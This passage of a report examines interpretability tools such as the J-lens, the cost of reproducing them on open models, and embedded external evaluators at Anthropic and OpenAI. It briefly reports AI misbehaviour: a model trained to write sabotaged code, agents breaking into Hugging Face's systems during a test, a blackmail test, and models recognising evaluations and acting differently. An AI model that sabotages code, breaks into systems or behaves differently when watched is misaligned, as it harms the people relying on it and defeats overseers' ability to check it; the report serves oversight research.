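Anthropic describes a model trained to write sabotaged code, in which patterns for "secretly" and "fraud" were active even on ordinary requests. An unmodified model showed no such patterns. Selected examples like this don't show how often the J-lens misses something or raises a false alarm, and Anthropic calls the method imperfect. A more systematic check would need many models with known faults.

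### What outsiders can repeat

Anthropic released code for the core methods, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open-weight models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

The method should be affordable for a small team. For a model with eight billion parameters and activations of 4,096 numbers, computing one full Jacobian takes 4,096 backward passes. This takes about 16 seconds for a 100-token text on an H100 at the speed assumed earlier. A thousand such texts would take 4.6 hours and cost $12 to $16.

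At that speed, the same calculation for Kimi K2 would take about 32 GPU-hours and cost $87 to $112. But engines such as vLLM and SGLang only run forward passes, so a team would need slower code that can calculate gradients across several servers.

A team could use these methods to repeat the blackmail test on an open model such as Kimi K2.5, which seems to recognise evaluations. The team could not check Anthropic's results for Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.6, because it has no access to those models' activations.

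### Access to closed models

Outside evaluators have usually worked with the text that closed models produce. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint exercise run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. This was more access than the public gets, but the chains of thought were still text written by the models.

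Anthropic and OpenAI promised more access in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

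Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the evaluators' case for such access. Tests on the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures. Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which Apollo links to the need for deeper access to models' internals. The Sonnet 4.5 result supports that last point.

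Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR staff had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six of them have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto the findings they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

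It is unclear whether METR's access includes activations. Raw activations would reveal some of the architecture, because hooks on every layer would show the number of layers and the residual stream's dimension. Anthropic could avoid this by providing only results, such as a list of active J-lens words. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it tries to share architectural details after an internal review when there is a strong reason to.

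OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares their work with METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | risks, incidents and company practices | internal systems, but not model architecture |
| METR, at OpenAI | misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | answers from model checkpoints, training and test transcripts, monitoring records |
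| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | whether models covertly work against their developer | selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | quality of the company's alignment tests | selected models, the tests and their results |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | faults that appear during training | model internals |

Only Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI clearly covers activations. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* reports that Goodfire's researchers will get internal signals from training runs and use them to look for problems that ordinary monitoring misses. The other assessors might be able to study activations too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive model checkpoints and source code when an evaluation requires them. With both, a team could attach hooks to record activations,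 provided OpenAI lets it run its own code on the checkpoint.

Goodfire's work is also the least like an independent inspection. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says it looks a lot like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four and asks what "deep access" means.

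Critics have similar doubts about the whole programme. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to speak to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

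Both companies still choose who gets in, so neither arrangement passes the commodity test.

### Are the important models closed?

The argument that laboratories will keep their advantage depends on three claims: the models that matter are closed, findings on smaller models don't apply to them, and only laboratories can pay for work on very large models.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the closed frontier by about four months. If so, outsiders can soon study an open model with roughly the same general abilities as today's closed frontier models. A probe or J-lens analysis could start within days of the open model's release.

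The newest suites of dictionaries for Gemma and Qwen came out 9 and 13 months after their models. Open models are four months behind the closed frontier, according to Epoch AI, so outsiders who depend on such suites are 13 to 17 months behind it. A team that needs a dictionary for only one layer can shorten this delay by training its own.

But researchers can't settle questions about a particular closed model by studying a similar open one. Two models with the same test scores may have had quite different training, so finding no sign of fabricated data in Kimi K2 is weak evidence about Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the most worrying incidents also involve models that nobody outside the company that built them can use yet. The claim that the important models are closed is therefore fairly weak for general research on how language models work, but it is correct for audits of deployed or unreleased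 models and would remain so even if the lag were shorter.

### Do findings carry over to larger models?

Many interpretability methods developed on small models also work on very large ones. In 2023 Anthropic developed its early work on sparse autoencoders using a model with one layer and 512 neurons, and the technique now works on a trillion-parameter model. Linear probes also seem to work across model sizes, since Chen and colleagues' probe for unsafe prompts did about as well on their smallest model as on their largest.

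Behaviours and mechanisms are less consistent across model sizes, as Read and colleagues' comparison of GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 with smaller models showed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also links a mechanism, latent planning, to model size, as its title indicates. A team that studied only small models might have no examples of such behaviour to test a monitor on.

Steering R1 fails before its "Okay" opening, which Goodfire had not seen in non-reasoning models. The cause may be R1's training rather than its size, since R1 differs from those models in both. A test that fits on one GPU would be to steer the much smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning and also released. If steering them fails before "Okay" too, size is probably not the cause.

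A small team can develop a method on a model with a few billion parameters and reasonably expect it to run on a much larger one, but the team should retest any claim about a particular behaviour at the larger size. Retesting on an open model now costs tens or hundreds of dollars for probes and a few thousand for a dictionary.

### Can only laboratories pay?

The cost depends on how much of a model a team wants to cover. Training one dictionary for each of Kimi K2's 61 layers would require about 2,000 terabytes of activations. If the team collected them all in one pass, a month of storage would cost about $40,000, and collection and training would add $5,200 to $6,700. Each server would have to write over 9 gigabytes per second to match Goodfire's speed, so the real cost would probably be higher. A foundation could fund this, but few small teams could pay for it from their ordinary budgets.

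Matching OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4, which has 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens, is harder. By the earlier formula, doing this for a single layer of Kimi K2 would cost $105,000 to $135,000 for training, plus $17,000 to $22,000 for collecting the activations. During training, the dictionary alone would fill 46 GPUs that have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Sparse kernels would reduce the arithmetic but not the memory needed.

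Public funding for this kind of work includes the NSF's award for NDIF, which averages $2.25 million a year, several times the cost of keeping Llama-3.1-405B running on two servers. Companies have far more to spend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, nearly 90 times the NDIF award's annual average, though the money covers much more than interpretability.

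Skilled people also work outside the laboratories. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion after OpenAI's staff had struggled to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. Goodfire stayed independent because its managers thought selling to several developers could be worth more in the long run. But investors had valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026, so its work on Kimi K2 shows what a well-funded outside company can do. An academic group with two engineers would take much longer to build the same system.
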